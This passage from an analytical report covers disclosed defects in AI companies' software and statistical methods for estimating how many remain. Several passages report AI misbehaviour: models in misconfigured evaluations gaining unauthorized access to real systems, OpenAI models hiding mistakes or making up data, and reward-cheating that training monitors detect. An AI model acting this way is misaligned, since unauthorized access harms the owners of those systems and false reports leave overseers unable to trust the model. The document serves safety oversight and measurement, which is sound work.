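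On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4, about 0.8 percent at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system divided its work sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the problem began, and took two more weeks to finish applying it on every platform.

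The measured extent of this bug depends on whether one counts users or requests. About 30 percent of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Even at the initial rate, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 percent chance of this if each request were independent. But the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some users had many bad answers and others had none. The share of requests misrouted also differed between platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

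On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally made very unlikely characters appear in answers, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The error affected three models, and Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug is harder to date. When a model writes, the software calculates the probability of each possible next word and chooses among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different mistake that the workaround had hidden. The mistake was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips.

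Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. Measured from the August change, the defect lasted between 9 and 18 days. But the compiler mistake had probably existed for more than eight months, and Anthropic's engineers had not introduced it. A record of defects should give separate dates for when a mistake entered the code and when it started to affect users.

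Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

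Anthropic announced on 12 September, in public status updates titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed measures against each. The first bug had appeared 38 days earlier.

Anthropic didn't mention any harm to safeguards in its account, so these three bugs count as serving defects but not necessarily as safety-relevant ones. They are still useful evidence about detection, because Anthropic needed weeks to diagnose faults that many users could see.

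Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that Xint, an outside company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, discovered a more recent defect in OpenAI's serving stack in August 2026. The defect made it possible to extract reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from customers. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, between 53 and 83 days after the discovery. OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix, and the date it introduced the flaw isn't public.

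### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had been connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, and in four incidents a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic traced all four to misconfigured evaluations built by the same outside partner. It believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

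Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing its transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. The earliest of the three was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set that the review had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

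According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's response suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair reading of the timing, but it can't be proved, because Anthropic might have reviewed the transcripts later for another reason. The timing does show that one company's disclosure can prompt another to search, so discoveries at different companies can cluster in the same few weeks even if the defects began months apart.

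| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | About 141,000 | 3 | 21 per million |
| Later, wider scan | About 481 million | 4 | 8 per billion |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mostly because they have different denominators. The July review covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. The later scan also included ordinary training and many other kinds of test. Neither rate measures how often misconfigurations occur, because a single mistake can affect thousands of transcripts and a model may do nothing harmful with the access.

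The later scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how sensitive the scan is. A scan that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The four may also be easier to recognize than others, because people already knew about them. The scan first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then used Claude to review them. It could miss incidents that left no such signs or that Claude misjudged.

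The number of events depends on whether an analyst counts incidents, runs or defects. There were four incidents but seven runs, because one incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same target. If all the environments shared one mistake, there was only one defect. The four incidents do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations in 2026, and both cases involved the contractor Irregular. The cases may not be independent, because a single mistake by a contractor can lead to disclosures at several of its clients, just as copied code can put the same flaw into several serving engines.

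### What companies choose to report

Companies decide which defects to disclose and in how much detail. Anthropic said it shared more technical detail than usual about the serving bugs because of their scope and complexity. Its April report on Mythos Preview omits some text to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information, although staff and some outside reviewers can see the omitted text.

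That report also shows that a public list can leave out many known defects. Before training, Anthropic checks its training tasks for mistakes, such as ways to earn a high reward without doing the work. It found and fixed "numerous" problems this way but didn't publish a number, so outsiders who want a base rate for this kind of software can't count them.

Changes in reporting policy can also change the count. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes the cases as unexpected or concerning behaviour. Such an incident may result from a software defect, but it may also be behaviour the model learned from training that worked as designed. It should enter a record of defects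 only if someone has traced it to a mistake.

Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. If both companies follow their plans, the number of public cases will probably rise after September 2026 even if the number of defects stays the same. The Linux kernel's CVE count rose for a similar reason when its developers began assigning CVEs themselves.

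Periodic reporting delays disclosure. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi, so a problem found in late July wouldn't appear until the next report unless the company announced it separately. A low count for the last few months of any such record may mean only that the reports haven't been published yet.

Comparing companies by their number of public defects would be misleading. Anthropic has eight of the ten cases in the first table and OpenAI has two, but Anthropic also publishes long reports about its own mistakes. This openness has brought it both credit and criticism. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad and ended up with a somewhat better opinion of the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst ones. The letter from Rep. Casar's office called the disclosed details "troubling on its own terms". A company that searches less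 or publishes less will avoid such criticism.

### What these cases can measure

The serving bugs that users complained about lasted from about one week to one month. The incidents in misconfigured tests went unnoticed for three to seven months, and the gap in the filters lasted almost a year. This fits the expectation that defects without visible symptoms last longer, but there are too few cases to estimate an average. The durations are also biased towards short ones, because defects that nobody has found yet are missing from the record.

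There is better evidence that these defects recur. Anthropic found separate errors that exposed reasoning to graders, and more than once it found new sources after believing it had removed nearly all of them. The defect also appeared at two companies with separate training stacks, so it is unlikely to have been one engineer's mistake, and finding one source is a good reason to search for others.

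A few results come from searches with a known method or amount of effort. Anthropic tested the programs that monitor its training on a varied set of known ways to cheat the reward. The monitors flagged about 90 percent of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe issues. This measures how well the monitors detect cheating by the model, but it doesn't show whether they would detect a grader reading the wrong text.

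In another test, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff use its models and found "several" new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Without an exact number, the discovery rate per week of search cannot be calculated. Some of the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about were still unrepaired, and it withheld details of these partly to keep them out of future training data. It had since patched only some of the new vulnerabilities.

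These reports are not enough to calculate how often AI companies find safety-relevant defects. OpenAI's scan of past runs found several affected models, but the number of runs it checked isn't public. In a hypothetical scan that found five affected runs, the rate would be 50% if 10 runs were checked but 1% if 500 were. It is also unknown how many searches found nothing and how many defects companies found but never reported.

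The published cases set a minimum for the number of defects found. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disclosed at least eight defects, of which five were safety-relevant: the two errors that exposed reasoning, the faulty training examples, the skipped filters and the misconfigured tests. If it published half of the comparable safety-relevant defects it found, it found about 10, but if it published only 2 percent, it found about 250. Both percentages are hypothetical, and nothing in the public record shows which is closer to the truth. Neither total includes defects that Anthropic hasn't found.

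## Transferring a rate to a proprietary AI system

AI companies have published too few cases to calculate a rate from, so an estimate for a proprietary system has to combine outside records with what the company knows about its own system. Because outside records fit some layers of the system far better than others, an analyst should estimate the four layers separately, decide how much weight to give outside records in each, and add the results.

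### One layer at a time

Rates are easiest to transfer for open-source components that the proprietary system shares with other software. A known flaw in such a component carries over if the company runs an affected version, its configuration uses the faulty code, and the system is exposed in a way that lets the flaw do harm. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a LiteLLM release from early 2026 in which attackers had hidden a back door that stole cloud credentials. A company that never installed that release didn't have the defect.

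An analyst can also use these three checks to make a forecast from a project's past record. Suppose a serving engine had 20 advisories last year (all figures here are invented). The company was running an affected version in 15 cases, 8 of those involved features it had switched on, and an attacker could have reached 3 of the 8. If next year is similar, the company should expect about 8 flaws in code it uses, about 3 of which an attacker could reach. The exposure check applies only to vulnerabilities, so the analyst should also search the project's ordinary bug reports for defects that do harm without an attacker.

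Matching versions can still miss some defects, because AI systems contain dependencies that no package manager records. Cesarano and Monperrus list one between a prompt and the format of the model's output. Suppose a grader finds the final answer by searching for a marker, and an update to the prompt changes that marker. The combination is defective even though neither component has a known flaw. Because the company created the combination, this defect should be counted with those in its in-house code.

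Modified copies inherit part of the public record. The average number of known flaws that are still open in a copy is roughly

open flaws ≈ u × s × d

where u is the number of fixes the public project makes per year, s is the share of those fixes that apply to code still in the copy, and d is the average delay in years before the company adds them. With invented values of 12 fixes, a 60 percent share and a delay of six months, the copy has about 3.6 known flaws at any time. If the delay grows to 18 months, it has about 11. Undiscovered flaws come on top of these, and the company's own changes count as in-house code.

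The company may not know which fixes it needs. A scanner that compares package names with advisories can miss a renamed copy or a single copied file. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) treats such a file as a dependency. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) uses the shared history of public code to detect known vulnerabilities in open-source forks, which are separately developed copies of a project. A company could similarly compare its private copies with the public history, but outsiders can't.

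For in-house code, only broad rates for similar software are available, and some are too broad to help. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) cites security researcher Ross Anderson's assumption of about one bug per 35 lines. At that rate, a million lines would contain about 29,000 bugs, but this doesn't show how many affect safety or how many will be found next year. The number of bugs found per year in software of similar purpose, age and rate of change is a better guide. For code that connects a new model to a training framework, Amazon's tests of such combinations are a closer match than any count of CVE entries.

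Almost no outside defect rates are available for safety-specific logic. Other companies' disclosures show which kinds of defects occur and that some recur, but they give only minimum counts. The estimate has to come mainly from internal records, such as repeated training runs, corrected graders, and comparisons of the number of requests served with the number filtered, so a company without these records has little basis for one. A company with several years of them should rely on them almost entirely.

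### How private systems differ from public ones

A difference between public and private software can affect how many defects people introduce, what share they detect, or what share of the detected defects they disclose. The next table gives the probable direction of each effect on a private system, but nobody has measured how large the effects are.

| Difference | Introduction | Detection | Disclosure |
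|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer outside readers | Little effect | Lower | Lower |
| Internal access to strong AI search tools | Lower if engineers check code before using it | Higher | Probably a lower share of finds |
| Rapid change and AI-written code | Higher in total, uncertain per line | Probably lower | Little effect |
| Custom hardware | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Few identical installations | Little effect | Lower | Lower |
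| No crash to reveal an error | Little effect | Lower | Lower |
| Fixes made in production without a CVE entry | Little effect | Little effect | Lower |

A forecast of what the company will find depends on how often defects are introduced and detected. How often they are disclosed matters only when someone uses public reports to estimate what the company finds.

Strong internal tools may make up for the lack of outside readers. SecurityWeek reported that Google itself had found more than 70 of the vulnerabilities fixed in two Chrome releases, probably with AI, though Google had not confirmed this. Google also lowered the rewards it pays outsiders for Chrome bugs. But a company with excellent tools may not use them on its graders. According to Help Net Security, half of the vulnerabilities that AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others.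 Google's researchers attribute the pattern largely to where people direct the tools. A company that directs its tools mainly at network security will therefore find mostly network flaws.

Rapid change adds more new code, and therefore more new mistakes. It also leaves less time to find them, although engineers remove some old defects when they replace code. Whether AI-written code contains more defects per line than human-written code depends on the model, the task and the amount of review. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own mistakes.

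Users of a popular public engine also test it, and they may run it with unusual settings or hardware. A private engine doesn't get this outside testing. Custom hardware makes this worse, since the company may be the only user of its compiler or of some of its low-level code. However, a large company handles so many requests that it may see rare failures that a small public user never would.

Defects that don't cause a crash are hard to find even in public software, and a private system has fewer people who might notice a strange result. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that current monitoring focuses on delays and error rates, so it fails to trace a change in a model's behaviour to its cause.

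Public and private records differ most in disclosure. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* explains that large cloud providers routinely fix AI-discovered vulnerabilities in production without requesting CVE entries. They typically reserve entries for third-party software and software that customers run on their own machines. AI companies serve many of their models the same way as these cloud services, so their repairs would rarely appear in the CVE list even if every repair fixed a vulnerability.

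Few findings from two large AI search efforts have become published CVE entries. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Google's security company Mandiant obtained tens of thousands of findings from AI searches of very large code bases, and SecurityBrief Asia reports 12 CVE entries so far. The Glasswing ratio of about 180 findings per entry does not justify multiplying a public count by 180, because some findings may be duplicates or false alarms, and others may be real flaws that are still waiting for a fix.

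### Open and closed software

A rate from public code might transfer to a proprietary AI system because some of the system's code is identical to public code, and people write the rest in the same languages and make the same kinds of mistakes. The rise in fixes at both Mozilla and Microsoft during 2026 suggests that search methods also carry over. Without a transferred rate, an estimate would have to rely on the company's own record, which may contain only a few discovered defects.

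Schryen's study is the main direct comparison of open-source and closed-source software. He chose 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, and matched them by function where he could. He took their published vulnerabilities from the NVD in January 2009 and searched vendors' websites and other databases for fixes.

The two groups looked similar in several ways. Vulnerabilities accumulated at a roughly constant rate in six of the eight open packages and six of the nine closed ones. The typical severity score was 5.7 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The median share of vulnerabilities without a fix was 17.6 percent for open packages and 30.4 percent for closed ones. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open. Microsoft, for example, had left 4 percent of the vulnerabilities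 in Office 2003 unfixed but 66 percent of those in Internet Explorer 7.

These results support using closed and open packages in the same reference class, but they don't show that one package's rate will apply to another. The next table converts Schryen's average intervals between disclosures into yearly rates for the four types of software with one closed and one open package.

| Type | Closed package, per year | Open package, per year | Open rate divided by closed |
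|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 27 | Firefox 2: 71 | 2.6 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 3 | Thunderbird 1: 26 | 8.8 |
| Web server | IIS 5: 8.9 | Apache 2: 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Office software | Office 2003: 19 | OpenOffice 2: 5.8 | 0.3 |

Predictions for the closed package based on the open one would have been almost exactly right for web servers, nine times too high for email programs and three times too low for office software. Schryen warns against judging security by these intervals, because he had no reliable figures for the size or market share of most packages. With only 17 packages, his tests could also easily have missed a real difference. The share of highly severe vulnerabilities was 46 percent for closed packages and 30 percent for open ones, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

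The bigger problem in applying the study to AI systems is that outsiders could still test its "closed" software. They couldn't read the source code of Windows, but anyone could buy a copy and attack it for as long as they liked, which isn't possible with a private training stack. The study also included only vulnerabilities with CVE entries, so it contains no evidence about misdirected rewards or other errors without a security impact. Its data end in 2009, long before AI search. The study gives good reason not to assume that private code is better or worse than public code, but a rate transferred to a private AI system still needs a wider range.

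### Combining an outside rate with the company's own finds

The gamma-Poisson model is a simple way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It assumes that the number of finds in t years follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, where λ is the unknown rate per year. Before looking at the company's finds, the analyst describes the plausible values of λ with a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has parameters α and β and mean α/β. α acts like a number of earlier finds, and β acts like the number of years it took to make them.

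If the company then makes x finds in t years, the update needs only addition:

α′ = α + x

β′ = β + t

estimated rate = α′/β′ = (α + x)/(β + t)

The symbols α′ and β′ stand for the parameters after the update.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst wants to estimate how many safety-relevant defects engineers will find each year in a company's in-house training code. Data from similar software suggest a rate of 2 a year, and the analyst gives this rate the weight of one year of data, so α is 2 and β is 1. The engineers then find 3 defects in half a year. The estimate becomes (2 + 3)/(1 + 0.5), or about 3.3 a year.

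Suppose the analyst trusts the outside rate less and gives it a quarter of that weight. Then α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the estimate is 3.5/0.75, or 4.7 a year. The estimate differs from the earlier one only because the analyst's opinion of the outside rate has changed.

The time t should include only periods when people were searching about as hard as the forecast assumes. If the engineers found nothing in half a year because nobody looked, t is zero and the estimate stays at 2. Entering 0.5 would wrongly count that half year as evidence of a lower rate and reduce the estimate to 1.3.

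### Choosing the weight

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they add data from old trials to the analysis of a new one. One standard tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power, a₀, between 0 and 1. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, a value of 0 discards the old data, and a value of 1 gives them the same weight as the new data.

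With Poisson counts and almost no other prior information, this amounts to multiplying both the old finds and the old years by a₀. If the reference systems had 40 finds in 20 years of combined operation, a₀ = 0.05 gives α = 2 and β = 1, as in the example. An analyst with several reference classes can choose a separate a₀ for each, for example to give more weight to the record of the public serving engine from which a proprietary one was derived than to the records of machine-learning libraries in general. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes methods that use separate values in this way.

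A few finds contain almost no information about the weight, so the company's data are a poor basis for choosing it. In the invented case, the model gives a similar chance of exactly 3 finds whether the weight is a quarter-year (5.3 percent), one year (6.6 percent) or four years (6.4 percent).

More data wouldn't remove the problem entirely. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022), Pawel, Aust and Held show that when analysts estimate the power from the data, old data never get full weight, even if they agree with the new data, and can lose all their weight if they conflict. Software that picks the weight automatically is therefore biased toward discounting old data.

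A better guide is how much the rates of comparable systems vary. If r is their average rate and τ² is the variance of their true rates, the matching weight in years is

β = r/τ²

For example, suppose people searched five systems for four years each and found 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16 defects. The rates are 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4 a year, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.875. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 2/4, or 0.5, in rates measured over four years. The remaining 1.375 reflects real differences between the systems, so β is 2/1.375, or about 1.5 years. The reference class contains 20 years of data, but a forecast for a sixth system should give it only as much weight as 1.5 years of data from that system. The weight should be lower still for a private AI system, which differs from all five in the ways listed above.

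Collecting more years of data from the same kind of system therefore helps less than one might expect. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) reaches a similar result for the power prior. If the old data set grows while its mismatch with the new data stays the same, the best value of the discounting parameter a₀ shrinks in proportion, and the amount of information borrowed approaches a limit.

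The analyst can also check a weight by looking at the range of rates it implies. With an average of 2 a year, a one-year weight implies 95 percent confidence that the true rate is between 0.2 and 5.6. A quarter-year weight widens that range to between almost zero and 10. Someone who wouldn't be surprised by a rate of 8 should not use the one-year weight. The analyst should choose the weight before looking at the company's finds, since it would otherwise be easy to pick the one that gives the most convenient answer.

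A mixture of priors is useful when the outside rate may be either quite accurate or irrelevant. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a method that combines a prior based on old data with a vague one and updates the balance between them using new data. Suppose the analyst starts with equal confidence in the four-year and quarter-year weights. If engineers find 3 defects in half a year, the balance hardly changes and the estimate is about 3.5 a year. If they find 12, nearly all the confidence shifts to the quarter-year weight and the estimate is 16.7 a year. The four-year weight alone would give only 4.4 a year, even though the engineers found defects at a rate of 24 a year.

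### From a rate to a range for next year

Even if the analyst knew the true rate, the number of finds would vary by chance. The forecast has to include this variation as well as the uncertainty about the rate. In the gamma-Poisson model, the probability of exactly k finds in the next year is

P(k) = [Γ(α′ + k) / (k! Γ(α′))] × [β′/(β′ + 1)]^α′ × [1/(β′ + 1)]^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Statisticians call this a negative binomial distribution, and most spreadsheets and statistics programs can calculate it.

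The next table applies the formula to the invented company, which had 3 finds in half a year. The first row doesn't use the outside rate.

| Weight of the outside rate | Estimated finds per year | 80% range | 95% range | Chance of more than 8 finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1 to 12 | 0 to 16 | 23% |
| 3 months | 4.7 | 1 to 9 | 0 to 13 | 12% |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 1 to 6 | 0 to 9 | 3% |
| 4 years | 2.4 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 6 | Less than 1% |

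If the company has enough engineers for eight repairs, the chance of running short is 12 percent with a three-month weight and 3 percent with a one-year weight. An analyst who can't defend either weight should report both figures or use the wider range.

The weight matters less as the company's record grows. If engineers continued to find six defects a year for five years, the one-year weight would give an estimate of 5.3 defects a year, and the three-month weight would give 5.8.

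### Adjusting for detection sensitivity

The figures in the table are forecasts of how many defects the company will find if it continues to search in the same way. Estimating how many defects are present also requires knowing the detection sensitivity. If a year's search finds 30 percent of the defects present, 3.3 expected finds imply about 11 defects, of which about 8 will remain unfound.

The reference rate also needs adjusting for differences in search sensitivity. Suppose searches of the reference systems find 60 percent of defects and the company's search finds 30 percent. With the same number of defects present, the company would find half as many, so the analyst should lower the reference rate from 2 finds a year to 1 before the update. With a one-year weight, the estimate falls from 3.3 to (1 + 3)/1.5, or 2.7 finds a year. At 30 percent sensitivity, that corresponds to about 9 defects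 present.

Crashes and silent errors need separate sensitivities, for the same reason that they need separate base rates.

### Adjusting for common causes

The Poisson model also assumes that finds are independent. Suppose all 3 finds came from one faulty function that engineers had copied into three graders. The company then has 1 original mistake in half a year. If the reference rate of 2 also counts original mistakes, the estimate is (2 + 1)/1.5, or 2 mistakes a year. If each mistake still appears in three places, the company should expect 6 finds a year.

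This forecast is higher than 3.3 and much less certain. The 80 percent range for the number of defects found widens from 1–6 to 0–12. The chance that the company finds none in a year rises from 8 to 22 percent, so a year without any would be weaker evidence of improvement.

Copied code can also make a reference class look larger than it is. If four serving engines contain copies of the same flawed file, the analyst should give their records of that flaw less weight than independent records.

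Defects in different layers of one company's system can also share a cause. One team may misunderstand the same rule in the training code and in a filter, or one AI tool may write similar mistakes in several places. Suppose the forecast for each of four layers has a standard deviation of 2 finds. The standard deviation of the total is 4 if the counts are independent and 8 if they are perfectly correlated. The analyst should calculate it both ways when the same people or tools work on every layer.

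### When to give a wide range or no number

The analyst should report a wide range when reasonable choices of reference class or weight lead to different decisions. The range should cover all of those choices, and the analyst should say which one matters most. If a public serving engine suggests 1 find a year and a set of training libraries suggests 10, reporting only the average of 5.5 would hide the disagreement the reader most needs to know about.

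A planned change in search methods calls for separate forecasts, as the Firefox record showed. A major rewrite similarly makes the company's own record a weaker guide to future finds. If engineers replaced most of the training code last month, most earlier defects were found in code that no longer runs. Those defects may still indicate how often this team makes mistakes, so the analyst can keep them at a reduced weight.

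The analyst should refuse to give a number for some questions, such as how many silent defects remain in safety-specific logic when nobody has run a check that could have found them. Sensitivity is then zero or unknown, and the gamma-Poisson formula would only return the analyst's starting assumption. The analyst can still list the types of defects that other companies have reported and name the checks that would make an estimate possible, such as reading a random sample of grader inputs.

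Outsiders who have only a company's public disclosures also know only a minimum count of the defects found. If the company won't share its internal count and the details of its searches, a regulator should record the rate as unknown rather than use the rate for public software.

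## Checking an estimate, or a claim that few defects remain

An analyst can back-test a forecasting method by choosing a past date, applying the method to the record as it stood then, and comparing the forecast with what people later found. The record must exclude entries and corrections added after that date. A single comparison shows little, so the analyst should repeat the test from several dates, noting each time how far the central estimate missed and whether the range contained the true number.

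### FIRST's forecast for 2026

Outsiders can rarely test a company's private forecasts, but FIRST publishes a yearly forecast of CVE entries. In February, its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 (FIRST, 2026). FIRST raised this to about 66,000 in June, and in November VulnCheck's count passed 100,000.

Press accounts describe the forecast's upper figure of about 118,000 differently. CSO Online's *CISOs must separate signal from noise as CVE volume soars* (2026) presents it as an extreme but plausible scenario. In Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, puts the chance of exceeding it at 10 percent.

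FIRST's release gives a 90 percent confidence interval from 30,012 to 117,673, so the figure is the upper end. The release doesn't state how the remaining 10 percent is split between totals below and above the interval. The median is 1.98 times the lower end, and the upper end is 1.98 times the median, which suggests an equal split, with a 5 percent chance of a higher total. Leverett's 10 percent chance of a higher total would fit only if there were almost no chance of a total below 30,012.

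The median forecast for 2026 was much too low. By mid-November, the count was already 64 to 69 percent above it, depending on who counted. FIRST reported an average error of 7.48 percent for its 2025 forecast, while the comparable error for 2026 was about 40 percent with six weeks left in the year.

The year's total may still have stayed within the interval. CVE.ICU counted 97,664 entries by mid-November, so the total would pass 117,673 only if new entries averaged more than about 417 a day for the rest of the year. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports nearly 17,500 new entries in the NVD in October, or about 565 a day, and that pace would bring the year to roughly 125,000. But Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) put the early-December count 114 percent above the total for all of 2025. That is about 103,000 to 107,000, depending on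 the 2025 total used, which implies a slower pace since mid-November than in October.

Even if the interval contained the actual value, one year is weak evidence that 90 percent was the right confidence level. A 50 percent interval would also contain the actual value in about half of all years. With ten back-tests, a well-calibrated 90 percent interval has about a 7 percent chance of missing three or more times, so three misses would be a good reason to distrust it. Width matters too, because a wide enough interval will nearly always contain the actual value, and the top of FIRST's interval was almost four times the bottom.

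### Why the forecast missed

FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 CVE entries for 2026 looked accurate in spring. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 entries from January to April, only 2 percent more than a third of that figure. Yet he reported that the count was 46.3 percent above FIRST's forecast, because he compared it with a monthly series that adds up to 43,757 for the year. He doesn't explain why this total differs from the published median. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, cites the 46.3 percent alongside the median of 59,427, although Gamblin calculated it from the lower monthly series.

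Gamblin attributed most of the early excess to GitHub and VulnCheck cataloguing older flaws. GitHub alone published 4,313 entries in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier. He then fitted a new model to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026. It gave 65,632 entries for the year and 5,784 for October, a third of the NVD's figure for that month.

Gamblin had warned that his model assumed publication practices would persist, and that the total could be lower if GitHub and VulnCheck finished working through old flaws. He also expected AI-assisted search to become important in the second half of the year, although he estimated that it still accounted for less than 1 percent of entries. The model could not reflect that expectation because it was trained on a period with no comparable change.

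Forecasters made a similar mistake much later in the year. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 entries by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. The year's average pace would have produced about 95,000. The count passed the forecast within two months because the pace was still rising.

A back-test over years of steady searching measures accuracy only under steady searching. The analyst should therefore include at least one start date just before a known change in search method, such as January 2026 for Firefox, and report the error for that date separately. If that error is large, a low average error from the steady years is no reason to trust the estimation method when the company is about to adopt a new search tool.

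### What a search with no finds shows

A company may also report that it searched and found nothing. The value of that result depends on how many independent trials the search included and how likely each was to reveal a problem.

If each trial has probability p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

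p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If engineers read 300 randomly chosen grader inputs and none contains a chain of thought, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all inputs do. In other words, if the true share were 1 percent or more, they would have had at most about a 5 percent chance of drawing such a clean sample.

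The rule has conditions that software searches often break:

- The trials must be independent. If 10,000 transcripts come from only 20 tasks and a defect affects whole tasks, the search is closer to 20 trials than to 10,000. The limit is then about 15 percent of tasks, not 0.03 percent of transcripts.
- The trials must resemble real use. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft 365 failed for about 80 percent of its customers in November 2026 because of a bug in a July update. The bug appeared only under higher loads than Microsoft had originally tested.
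- The people or tools checking the trials must recognize every failure. If they recognize only 30 percent of the faulty grader inputs, the limit after 300 clean inputs is 3/(0.3 × 300), or 3.3 percent.
- The system must stay the same. Trials from before a rewrite of the grader don't count towards a limit for the new one.

Like Böhme's residual risk, the limit applies to how often failures occur, not to how many defects exist.

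For a specific defect, Bayes' rule is more direct. It requires a prior probability, which is how likely the analyst thought the defect was before the search:

probability after no finds = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

Here q is the prior probability and s is the sensitivity of the search. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50 percent likely that a grader sees the chain of thought, and a search with 30 percent sensitivity finds nothing. The probability falls to 0.35/0.85, or 41 percent. The next table gives the result for other invented values.

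| Sensitivity of the search | Prior of 50% falls to | Prior of 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Repeating a weak search helps only if the repeats are independent. If the prior probability of a defect is 50 percent, nine independent searches with 30 percent sensitivity would lower it to below 5 percent if they all found nothing, but nine identical runs of one tool may provide no more evidence than the first.

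### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 explain how little testing can establish about very reliable software: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both consider targets such as one failure in a billion hours, which regulators associate with the most critical aircraft systems.

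By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Engineers can add evidence from the development process, similar products or mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence was useful but far too weak to make up the difference between feasible testing and the testing required.

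Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid an infeasible amount of testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The combination can be much more reliable than any one version if the versions fail independently. But to rely on that independence, engineers would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which also takes an infeasible amount of testing.

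The same limit matters more in training than in serving. A company that serves 10 million requests a day gets 3 million trials in about seven hours, enough to show that a failure rate is below one in a million if an automatic check that recognizes every failure finds none. Training runs are much rarer, and a company would need about 300 clean runs to show that fewer than 1 percent have a defect in reward routing. At 20 runs a year, that would take 15 years, and engineers would replace the training stack several times before then.

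Better design can reduce the dependence on testing. If the software deletes the chain of thought before sending the answer to a separate machine that runs the graders, reviewers can concentrate on the deletion code. They still need to check that the chain of thought can't reach the graders by another route.

### Measuring sensitivity

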